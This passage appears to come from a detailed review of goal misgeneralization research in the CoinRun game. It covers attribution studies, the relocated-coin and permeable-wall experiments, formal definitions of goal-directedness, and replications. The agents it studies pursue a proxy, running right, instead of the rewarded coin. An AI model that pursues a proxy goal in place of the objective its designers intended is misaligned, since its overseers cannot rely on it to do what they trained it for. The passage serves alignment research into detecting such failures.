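When the researchers grouped the activations instead of the attributions, one of 16 features responded to coins and another to long walls that face left. The network could therefore detect both things that mark the end of a level. Coins usually had a positive attribution, meaning that they raised the value function's estimate of future reward.

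The coin feature carried information about both the coin and movement to the right. For each position in the game picture, the researchers looked for the example that activated the feature most strongly there. On the right, these examples contained coins. In the upper left corner, the feature responded strongly when the horizontal velocity square was white, meaning the character was running right at full speed. The researchers explain that features can detect unrelated things in different places because the velocity squares always occupy the same corner.

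The left half of this display was mostly blank because coins never appear in the left half of the picture in ordinary CoinRun. The character is always in the centre and approaches the coin from the left, and the level ends when it touches the coin. If the agent ran past a relocated coin, the coin would move into the left half, where the network had never seen one.

The researchers also found a case where the network seemed to detect a coin that was not there. They looked for errors by checking steps where things went much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one such step, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent and immediately fell back. The cause was a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall.

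This is direct evidence that a coin-like shape can raise the value estimate. But the shape was beside a wall, where coins always are in training, so the example does not show whether the shape would have had the same effect in the middle of a level. It also does not show that the agent was trying to reach it. The researchers say such errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### Sharing the credit between coin and wall

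The study's most important remark about the coin comes in a discussion of attributions with the wrong sign. In one picture, the saw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it, though a saw should always be bad for the agent. The researchers' best guess was collinearity, which means that two or more causes occur together so consistently that the data can't separate their effects. Their example was that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level.

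The study illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or it could add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. In ordinary levels the result would be much the same.

The researchers did not work out what would happen if coin and wall appeared separately, but their numbers make this easy to do. If the coin contributes c and the wall contributes w, training requires only that

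c + w = 2

When the coin appears alone, the estimate changes by c, and when the wall appears alone, it changes by 2 − c. The table applies this to the researchers' two examples and adds a third, in which the coin contributes nothing.

| Contributions | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin +1, wall +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Coin 0, wall +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

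All three networks would give the same estimates throughout training. In a level with the coin halfway along, the first would raise its estimate a little at the coin and again at the wall. The second would raise it sharply at the coin and lower it at the wall, while the third would react only to the wall.

In this simple model, we could tell which network we had from the coin's attribution, which would be 1, 3 or 0. The positive attributions the researchers found would then rule out the third network. But the two contributions in this model add up, while a real network may respond to the coin only when there is a wall beside it.

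Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which they set to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while another method, Shapley–Shubik, gives each input half. They think preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

If the first input is the strength of the coin signal and the second is the strength of the wall signal, integrated gradients would credit the coin with the entire rise in the estimate. But without the wall, the smaller input would be zero, so the coin alone would add nothing. The coin can therefore have a large positive attribution in ordinary levels even if the network ignores coins everywhere else.

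### What attribution could not settle

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already published a method for testing such interpretations. They examined how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a network's output. Of the 46 claims about game-playing agents they collected from 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommended changing the game itself and checking whether the agent responded as the claim predicted.

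In the Atari game Breakout, a saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball at it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, another Atari game, the maps highlighted the score on the screen. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse to varying degrees, often because it died early, but the maps stayed much the same. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them.

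Their experiments used other games and other attribution methods, so they do not show that the CoinRun attributions were wrong. The CoinRun researchers had also done more than most of the surveyed work by editing the network and making saws invisible. But their interventions concerned hazards. To test the coin in a corresponding way, they would have had to move it away from the wall and watch where the agent went.

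Blinding the agent to coins in ordinary levels would not have been an adequate substitute. Even an agent that normally looked for the coin might have kept running right when it saw none, and touched the coin at the end. An unchanged number of completed levels would therefore have shown only that the agent could manage without the coin feature, not what it did when it had a choice.

The evidence about coins also came almost entirely from the value function. Even if the value function's estimate rose for every coin, wherever it was, the policy might still make the agent run past it.

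A later theoretical paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), gives another reason for caution. It proves that some attribution methods, including integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing when people use them to infer a model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that if the question is specific enough, running the model many times on suitable inputs can work better than many complicated attribution methods.

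The 2020 researchers listed the strange behaviour of attribution, and how far it can be trusted, among their open questions. They suggested that the correlation between coins and walls might explain odd attributions, but they did not test whether the coin or the wall guided the policy. In 2021 Langosco and colleagues ran the same trained network in levels with the coin moved, and one of the 2020 researchers commented on their analysis.

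## The experiment that moved the coin

Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey moved the coin in 2021 because they wanted an example of a failure that others had described in theory. They met through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research on AI safety. They released a preprint in May 2021. A month later, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) gave a shorter account on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Koch's user name is jbkjr.

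### The theory behind the test

The theory came mainly from two texts published in 2019. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained system might pursue a different objective from the one its designers rewarded, even if the reward was exactly right. Training would not correct the difference as long as both objectives led to the same behaviour there. Vladimir Mikulik's forum post *2-D Robustness* distinguished whether a system's abilities still work in a new setting from whether it still aims at the same thing.

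According to jbkjr and Langosco, research on robustness usually dealt with systems that either did well in a new setting or failed to do anything useful. The team needed an agent that failed while still playing its game skillfully. In a later conference talk, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to illustrate both kinds of failure. Changing the image contrast caused a capability failure, while moving the coin left the agent's abilities intact.

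Langosco and colleagues (2022) give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn abilities that carry over, and there must be a proxy that matches the reward in training but not in the test. Both are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent may still learn the intended objective. CoinRun met both without any changes, since OpenAI had designed its levels to be varied and the right-hand end could serve as the proxy.

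The team also hoped for a memorable example like CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. That example had made the problem of badly chosen rewards easy to explain. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda praised the videos of the CoinRun agent but found the shared folder hard to navigate, and he suggested short clips that would be easier to pass around.

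### Ordinary training, then a moved coin

The agents trained on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version, at its hard setting, for 200 million steps. They learned with PPO and had no memory, so they chose each action from a single picture. According to Langosco and colleagues, each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

Overfitting by memorizing levels is an unlikely explanation for what followed, because the agents trained on ten times as many levels as the most demanding Procgen games had required to close the generalization gap.

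In ordinary levels, the trained agent reliably reached the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent still avoided hazards and ran to the right-hand end, but it usually missed the coin, touching it only by chance. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's work on the same problem, described the agent as running to the far right of the level and jumping.

In the conference proceedings, Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds (training runs with different random starting points). In a later version of the paper, they write only "multiple random seeds".

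The team also tested the network from the 2020 study on levels where they had moved the coin. Even without the velocity squares, it ran past coins that were not at the end, as their own agents did, although the 2020 study had found that it detects coins. Jacob Hilton, one of the 2020 researchers, commented on the post that the CoinRun agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

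### One unaltered game and three altered ones

In the main CoinRun experiment, the team changed only the test levels. In their first maze experiment, they also had to change the training levels, because Procgen's Maze places the cheese that the mouse is looking for at random, and no location reliably predicts the reward. Following a suggestion by Hubinger, they put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. The trained mouse then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

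The coin already had a fixed place in OpenAI's benchmark. The CoinRun result is therefore less open than the maze result to the objection that the experimenters created the failure themselves by removing variety from the original game.

The team's other two demonstrations also used modified training levels:

- In a second maze, an agent that had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, in 102 trials that left out cases where the line blocked the way to the gem.
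- In Keys and Chests, a game that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but after training with few keys it collected every key before opening the remaining chests when keys were plentiful.

The second maze is a less clear case than CoinRun. A yellow line has both a colour and a shape, and the reward in training doesn't indicate which one the designers care about. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the gem is a failure only if they meant the agent to collect lines. In CoinRun, the coin looks the same in both kinds of level and remains the only source of reward.

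### Two outcomes on one chart

To find out how easily training could prevent the failure, the team trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. A chart in the 2022 paper covers probabilities of random placement from 0 to 20 per cent and shows how often each agent displayed capability failure or goal misgeneralization. The team counted goal misgeneralization whenever an agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

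Langosco and colleagues report that they measured the frequency of capability failures in the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end, and the frequency of goal misgeneralization in levels where the coin is always placed at random. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco had described both measurements as if they came from the relocated-coin levels.

If the 2022 description is correct, subtracting the sum of the two frequencies from 100 would not give the share of levels in which an agent got the coin. The capability curve also doesn't directly show how often the agents died after the coin moved. Both sets of levels had the same kinds of terrain and hazards, so the death rates were probably similar for an agent that mostly ran right, but the chart alone can't confirm this.

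### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins can still collect many of them. It has to cross the whole level to reach the end, and a coin at a reachable spot is often on or near its path. It may also hit a coin in the air while jumping over obstacles. In a 2023 rerun of the test, an agent trained on ordinary levels got the relocated coin 59.13 per cent of the time.

The average reward therefore overstates what the agent learned. To correct for this, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would touch it by accident. This policy differs from the masked policy in the Procgen paper, which couldn't see the saws or the ground either.

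The chart's vertical axis shows how often agents failed, so the coin-blind baseline must be a rate of missed coins. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level had a rate of goal misgeneralization below this baseline, which suggests that seeing the coin made some difference to them.

The following table illustrates the comparison with invented numbers, in which all three agents die or get stuck equally often in the relocated-coin levels.

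| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the coin | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Trained with the coin always at the end | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| Trained with a few random coins | 82% | 13% | 5% |

In this example, the agent in the second row gets 56 per cent of the coins, but a coin-blind agent would get 50 per cent by accident. Only the other 6 percentage points are evidence that the coin affected the agent's behaviour. Most of the time it still acts like a coin-blind one.

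The real result means something similar if the coin-blind policy survived about as well as the trained agents. An agent that dies early can't reach the end, so extra deaths would also lower its rate of goal misgeneralization. If survival was similar, the trained agents must have collected somewhat more coins than they would have by chance. In that case, Langosco and colleagues' statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is a little too strong.

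A small effect of this kind could occur even if the agent had no desire for coins, not even a weak one. In training, the agent may have learned a few movements that helped it touch the coin in the last steps of a level, and it may sometimes have repeated them when a coin appeared earlier. The unfamiliar sight of a coin in the middle of the level could also have changed its path.

### The effect of 2 per cent

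Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. The reader adamShimi, commenting on the chart in jbkjr and Langosco's post, estimated that 2 per cent cut the rate to about a third of what it had been.

Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels. That is four times the size of the standard Procgen training set, so the agents had many examples of coins in unusual places.

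A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, helps to explain why a small share can matter so much. Let q be the share of training levels with a random coin, and a the chance that an agent that only runs right touches such a coin by accident. Suppose also that the agent never dies. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses this fraction of the available reward:

loss = q(1 − a)

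When q is zero, the loss is zero, so training does not favour the coin over the right-hand end. If q is 0.02 and a is 0.5, the loss is 1 per cent, and PPO can gain a small amount of reward by changing the policy. Increasing q further only strengthens this incentive.

Episodes in which the agent misses the coin also take up a disproportionate share of training time. An agent that runs past the coin stays in the level until the limit of 1,000 steps. If an ordinary episode lasts about 100 steps, the average OpenAI gave for the original game, and the agent misses the coin in 1 of every 100 episodes, that one episode accounts for 1,000 of about 10,900 steps, or roughly 9 per cent of the agent's experience. This is a rough estimate, because the Procgen levels may have a different average length.

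Agents that trained with some randomly placed coins had already practised on levels like those in the test, so their improvement does not show that they could cope with a kind of level they had never seen. The test was out-of-distribution only for agents that had trained with every coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction when they exempt this experiment from their rule that an agent must not see the test environment during training. To use this remedy elsewhere, designers would have to know which feature of the training data might later change.

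Added variety had a different effect in the first maze experiment, where the team let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because the cheese was still near the corner. In CoinRun, the randomly placed coins could be anywhere the character could reach, so running to the end often did not help it find them.

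### Why capability failures became more common

As the share of random coins increased, capability failures also became more frequent. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi asked why, and guessed that a few random coins might lead an agent to attempt something more complicated than running to the right before it was skilled enough to succeed. None of the five comments on the post is a reply from the team.

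His guess is plausible, because looking for coins is harder than running right. Reaching a coin on a ledge may require an extra jump near a saw or an enemy, and an agent that has passed the coin has to turn back, which ordinary CoinRun never requires. The agents also had no memory, so they lost track of any coin that went off the screen.

The team's definitions of the outcomes may also have contributed. Suppose two agents encounter a coin on a ledge and neither reaches it. An agent that runs right continues to the end of the level, so its episode doesn't count as a capability failure. An agent that pursues the coin may keep jumping below the ledge until time runs out. Its episode counts as a capability failure because it reaches neither the coin nor the end, even though it may be just as good at jumping.

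If the team measured capability failures in each agent's own training environment, the levels would also have become harder as more coins were moved. Running all the agents on the same ordinary levels, with every coin at the end, would test these explanations. An agent that had become worse at crossing terrain would still fail more often there. If the failures came mainly from attempts to reach awkwardly placed coins, most of the difference in failure rates should disappear.

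### A new name and a formal definition

The team first called the failure "objective robustness failure" because the agent's capabilities were robust to the change in the levels but its objective was not. In the acknowledgements of the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues thank Rohin Shah for proposing the present name, "goal misgeneralization". The old wording remains in the chart of the published conference version, which labels the coin-blind baseline "fully objective nonrobust".

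The 2022 paper also adds David Krueger as an author and no longer lists James Le. Laurent Orseau joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors and appears only on the later version. In 2018, he and two colleagues published a way to distinguish agents, which act to achieve something, from devices, which only respond to their inputs. The 2022 paper bases its formal definition on that work.

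The 2021 preprint had no such definition. The team used the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an agent appears to pursue, and relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. They wrote that a more rigorous account was desirable but outside the project's scope.

The formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in an episode:

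p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible objectives R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing the objective R would produce the trajectory, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that the device d would produce it. The weights η describe how plausible each objective or device was before anyone saw the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). The second condition means that the policy's behaviour is easier to explain as the pursuit of some objective than as a set of fixed responses.

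Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on artificial paths through a 20 by 20 grid. Some paths led to the old position of a goal that had moved, and others began with random steps to imitate a loss of ability. In CoinRun, they counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the character missed the coin and reached the end. This is much easier to measure, but it requires the experimenters to guess a suitable proxy in advance.

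### The claim to be first

The team's claim to be first varies slightly between texts. jbkjr and Langosco write, "To date, there has not been an empirical demonstration of objective robustness failures." *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Langosco and Sharkey wrote for the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims "the first explicit empirical demonstrations of objective robustness failures".

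In the official abstract for the 2022 conference, Langosco and colleagues keep the word "explicit" and change the name of the failure. In the paper itself, they claim "the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization", without "explicit", and add that the failure had not been "the focus of any previous academic work".

The word "explicit" narrows the claim by allowing that someone might already have seen a capable agent follow a proxy in a changed environment without presenting this as a separate kind of failure. In the 2021 preprint, Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that people working with deep reinforcement learning might already be generally aware that such failures were possible, but they had found little discussion of them as a separate category.

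## What the agent was pursuing: the coin, the wall or the right-hand side

The relocated-coin test showed that a trained agent usually runs past the coin, but not exactly what it was heading for, because the wall, the end of the level and the right-hand side all lie in the same direction. The result also seemed to conflict with the 2020 study, in which a coin feature raised the value estimate. A difference between the two agents can't explain this apparent conflict, because the 2020 network also ran past relocated coins.

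### One network, two outputs

In the 2020 network, the image-processing layers output 512 numbers, which both the critic and the actor use. One output unit computes the value estimate from them. Nine others each score one action, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. Each output unit has its own weights, so the critic can use information that has no effect on the actor.

Suppose a coin comes into view and changes the 512 numbers by Δ. If w stands for the critic's weights and u_a for the weights of action a, then

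change in the value estimate = w · Δ

change in the score of action a = u_a · Δ

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If the coin adds the same amount to all nine scores, the character behaves the same way, even though the value estimate may have risen. The 2020 researchers focused on the value function, so their attributions fit this case just as well as one in which the actor follows coins.

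The game's design also makes the coin more useful to the critic than to the actor. The correct value estimate rises when the end of a level comes into view, and the coin is a good sign of the end. The best action changes much less, because an agent that is already running right can usually keep running right.

### Repeating the attribution with the coin moved

In their 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco asked whether the critic still assigned value to a coin that the actor passed by, or whether the coin affected neither. They applied the 2020 researchers' tools to the 2020 network in levels with moved coins, and found that the coin generally no longer had any positive attribution.

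jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the search for features in the altered levels. In ordinary levels, one feature had stood out as a coin detector. In the altered levels, several features had coins among their strongest examples, some of them mixed with saws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network appeared to be sensitive to the coin, but they couldn't tell exactly how.

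They thought they got a clearer answer from a simpler test, in which they followed the value estimate through one episode. They found it plausible that the estimate reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right. They concluded that actor and critic had both learned to favour the proxy over the coin. In the comments, adamShimi asked whether they had tried several episodes.

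Jacob Hilton pointed out that the team had mixed the two versions of the game, so the velocity squares were missing as well. This could matter especially for the coin feature, since it also responded to the horizontal square. Hilton noted that networks trained on each version were available, so the team could have checked.

Hilton also questioned how the team had chosen the features. The team had used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to compute their attributions, so it could have missed the coin feature if that feature still raised the value estimate, but only weakly. He suggested selecting the features in ordinary levels and computing the attributions in altered ones.

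If the coin's attribution still fell, the early layers might be responding less strongly to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might be giving the same response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

Finally, he warned that most of a feature's example pictures may contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight, because the tools display the patches that activate it most strongly. He thought something similar had happened in the 2020 study, where all the examples for one feature contained saws, although the feature often responded to platforms without saws.

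His comments mainly weaken the claim that the critic had stopped valuing the coin.

### The critic and the end wall

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic again. They compared its estimates for 950 images with and without a coin, and drew attribution maps for ordinary and relocated-coin levels. Their mapping method was simpler than the 2020 study's. They averaged the gradient of the value estimate over the colours at each pixel, divided each map by its largest value and blurred it slightly.

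In both kinds of level, the end wall had large attributions, while the coin, the enemies and the saws had them only occasionally. The team looked only at the size of each attribution because the signs were again hard to interpret: saws sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. They concluded that the wall appeared to affect the estimate more than the coin did, but that the coin might still have some effect.

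Pixel gradients are weak evidence even for that. They measure the effect of a tiny change in colour, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing a whole coin. Because the team scaled each map to its own maximum, equally strong colours in two maps can represent very different changes in the estimate. Comparing the estimates for two images that differ only in whether they contain a coin avoids both problems.

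Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used this kind of edit on a PPO agent in another game, Crafter. They changed only one thing in a game state and recorded how the critic's prediction changed. The critic relied heavily on the agent's inventory, the tools and materials it was carrying, as a measure of progress through the episode. The end wall may be a similar measure of progress in CoinRun, since its appearance in training meant that the coin was close.

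### A wall the character can pass through

Testing the actor requires observing where the character goes. In ordinary levels, a solid wall stops the character, so an agent that seeks the wall and one that keeps moving right end up in the same place. In a relocated-coin level from the 2023 rerun, *CoinRun*, the agent is stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it. It could have been aiming for the wall or trying to get past it.

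To separate these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic gave its highest estimate to the spot just in front of the wall. This is consistent with an actor that moves right whenever it can. If its goal had been to stay beside the wall, or to reach the places its critic rated highest, it should have stopped there.

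The result also suggests that the agent rarely, if ever, stops at a wall. If it had a 2.6 per cent chance of stopping at each one, independently of the others, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of passing through all 114.

The test is weaker evidence against the possibility that the agent had learned to approach walls but not to stop at them. Such an agent might also run through a permeable wall, because training episodes ended when the character touched the coin beside the wall and the agent never had to learn what to do next. Once through, an agent drawn to the wall should turn back, while one that moves right should carry on.

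The actor and critic can disagree like this because the network doesn't learn during the test. Suppose the critic estimates a 0.98 chance of success in front of the wall and 0.60 behind it. These numbers are invented, but they show what PPO would make of the step through the wall:

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.60 − 0.98 ≈ −0.38

In training, a negative surprise of this size would usually make the action less probable. But the wall was solid in training, so such a surprise never occurred, and the agent is not updated during the test.

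The 2022 result suggests that the critic responds mainly to the wall, while the actor learned to move right. The 2021 post had described them as sharing a proxy. Langosco and Sharkey wrote, less specifically, that the agent had learned to "reach the far right end of the level", and Shah and colleagues also describe its goal as reaching the end of the level. These descriptions predict the agent's behavior when the wall is solid, but "move right" predicts it better when the agent can pass through the wall.

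### Why moving right may be easier to learn

The team had already suggested in 2021 that the actor's proxy might be a direction of movement. Langosco and Sharkey called this an action-space proxy and proposed that training favours it because the corresponding policy, moving as far right as possible, is so simple. They also wrote that a network is more likely to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler than the real objective, provides a signal more often or is easier to predict.

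CoinRun fits this explanation well. The coin is usually off the screen, so an agent has to learn to run right anyway. Once it has, it gains little in ordinary levels by also learning to look for the coin.

The team gave the same explanation for their first maze experiment, in which the mouse went to the upper right corner. In the comments, adamShimi objected that finding a corner is considerably more complex than always moving right. In a maze, the mouse may have to move left or down to get around a wall. Later research on one of the maze agents found that it responded to the cheese more than the first descriptions suggested.

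### Looking for the coin inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 by 5 region in the upper right corner. The agent was tested in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close by. Mini and colleagues concluded that it pursued more than one goal, depending on the maze.

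They also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the agent's most probable action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze.

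The best comparable evidence for CoinRun points the other way. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on ordinary levels and another on levels with relocated coins. They then trained two controllers to decide when the second agent should take over from the first. One controller received the game image as input, while the other received only the activations from the second-to-last layer of the first agent's policy. The table shows how often each controller handed control to the second agent.

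| What the controller saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| The ordinary agent's internal numbers | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller with the picture asked for help only when there was a coin. The other tended to ask near ledges, where many coins lay, and its requests did not seem to depend on the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

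The experiment supports a more limited conclusion because the controller did very well by asking near ledges, so learning to use a faint coin signal may have added little. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the same internal numbers would be a more direct test. The 2020 researchers also found their coin feature in a much earlier layer of a different network. A network could detect coins in its early layers and lose most of that information by the time it chooses an action.

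Trinh and colleagues also had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. It asked most often at the far right wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. They write that the agent may realize there is no coin at the wall and that the level isn't ending. A simpler explanation is that it had never spent time against the wall in training, because the coin had always ended the episode first.

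### Agents and devices

Whether moving right counts as pursuing a goal depends on what a goal is. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if an agent explains it better than a device, so that p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). If an observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, the probability of an agent is

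P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The method comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. In their experiments, an agent usually takes one of the best actions for reaching its goal but sometimes makes a mistake. A device follows a table that gives an action for each combination of what is in front of it and what it did last. They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with coloured balloons. Each number in the following table is the negative logarithm of the probability that an explanation assigns to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

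| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The wall follower is the most relevant to CoinRun. Orseau and colleagues write that a simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front, explains its path much better than saying it wants to avoid walls. "Run right, and jump if something is in the way" looks like a rule of the same kind.

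The artificial grid paths on which Langosco and colleagues tested their definition were of four kinds.

| Kind of path | Route | Position of the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | Shortest route to the usual goal square | The usual square |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual goal square | A random square |
| Capability failure | Random steps, unless the path crosses a familiar route to the goal | The usual square |
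| Robust agent | Shortest route to the real goal | A random square |

The definition should identify only the goal misgeneralization paths. These lead directly to one square, usually the wrong one, so a goal explains them well. The capability failure paths can also miss the reward, but no goal explains their random steps well.

The team did this calculation only for the grid, not for CoinRun. A small example, not from their paper, suggests that the CoinRun agent might not pass. Suppose a character runs along an empty row of the 20 by 20 grid until it reaches the right-hand edge. It could be an agent whose goal is the last square, or a device that moves right whenever the way is clear and its last move was to the right. Both explanations predict the steps equally well.

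The prior weights then decide the matter. There are 400 possible goal squares, so each has a weight of 1 in 400. There are four possible moves, so a quarter of all response tables contain the rule. Ignoring the first step and explanations that fit the path badly, we get

p_agt(τ) / p_dev(τ) ≈ (1/400) / (1/4) = 1/100

By this calculation, the runner is almost certainly a device, so running past a coin would not count as goal misgeneralization under the definition.

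The answer depends on the list of possible goals. With only four goals, the number Orseau and colleagues used, the two explanations would be equally good. A real level is also much more complicated than an empty row. A table of responses to every possible picture of saws, enemies and chasms would be enormous, whereas "get as far right as possible without dying" is short.

Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as wanting to win is far simpler than listing its weights. By that standard, the CoinRun agent would probably count as an agent after all.

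Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call their result a subjective probability. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grids. To apply it to CoinRun, researchers would have to choose a set of goals and a set of devices, and those choices could determine the answer.

### A description of behaviour or of the network

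Langosco and Sharkey's notion of a behavioural objective is looser, because a description of the agent's goal only has to help predict what the agent does. By this standard, the CoinRun agent pursues the right-hand side. That description predicts its path better than "seeks the coin" when the coin is moved, and better than "stays at the wall" when the wall is permeable.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to quantify such descriptions. The measure is how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. An experimenter could calculate this for the coin, the wall and the distance travelled to the right. The three results would be nearly the same in ordinary levels, so the experimenter would still need levels in which the three goals require different actions.

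Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and adding conditions always yields more goals that fit the same behaviour. They conclude that goal-directedness only describes how well a formal model fits a system. In CoinRun, the permeable wall helps distinguish "move right" from "stay at the wall", but it can't distinguish "move right" from "move right for 1,000 steps", because every episode ends by then.

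*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, in the team's second maze, agents' choices between a yellow gem and a red line were clearly correlated with their choices between a green line and a red line. This suggests that what looked like a preference for shape came from which colour channel of the picture a network happened to use to detect its goal.

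Despite Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, the behavioural description "move right" is still useful because it makes predictions that can fail, one of which was tested with the permeable wall. But to support a claim about what is inside the network, researchers would have to find a part of it that represents the right-hand side or the end of the level, then change that part and see whether the character went somewhere else, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

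The 2020 edits don't provide this evidence, because they concerned saws and enemies. The actor may not need such a part. If its final layer scored "right" above the other actions in almost every picture, and the rest of the network raised the score for jumping when an obstacle was near, the character would cross most levels safely. The agent would then appear to pursue the right-hand side without representing a destination.

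## Replications and later uses of the moved coin, 2022 to 2026

Other researchers soon got the same result with agents they had trained differently. DeepMind repeated the relocated-coin test in 2022. A 2023 paper used it to demonstrate a way of repairing the agent, and a 2024 paper used it to study when an agent should ask for help. Writers on AI risk also made the test a stock example, but their accounts left out several of its details.

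### DeepMind's agents

Shah and colleagues changed most of the training set-up. They used a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and trained on almost 100 million levels, about 1,000 times as many as the original team. Their network had an LSTM, so the agent could in principle remember a coin after it went off the screen. They averaged their results over ten random seeds and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

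Agents trained with the coin at the end still ran to the end and typically missed a coin in the middle, so neither a lack of memory nor a shortage of levels can explain the failure.

Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible and tested the agent again. Its average reward was nearly identical, which suggests that it had been hitting the visible coins by accident on its way to the end. This comparison is cleaner than the original team's coin-blind baseline because the same agent, with the same ability to survive, plays in both conditions. The original agents had misgeneralized less often than their baseline, so seeing the coin may have affected them slightly. In DeepMind's agents, any such effect was close to zero on average, although an agent that veered towards some coins and jumped over others could produce the same average.

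### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues varied the training levels by setting the coin's position as a percentage of the level's length and letting the coin drop until it landed on something solid. They trained one agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent. In the test, it went for coins anywhere in the level.

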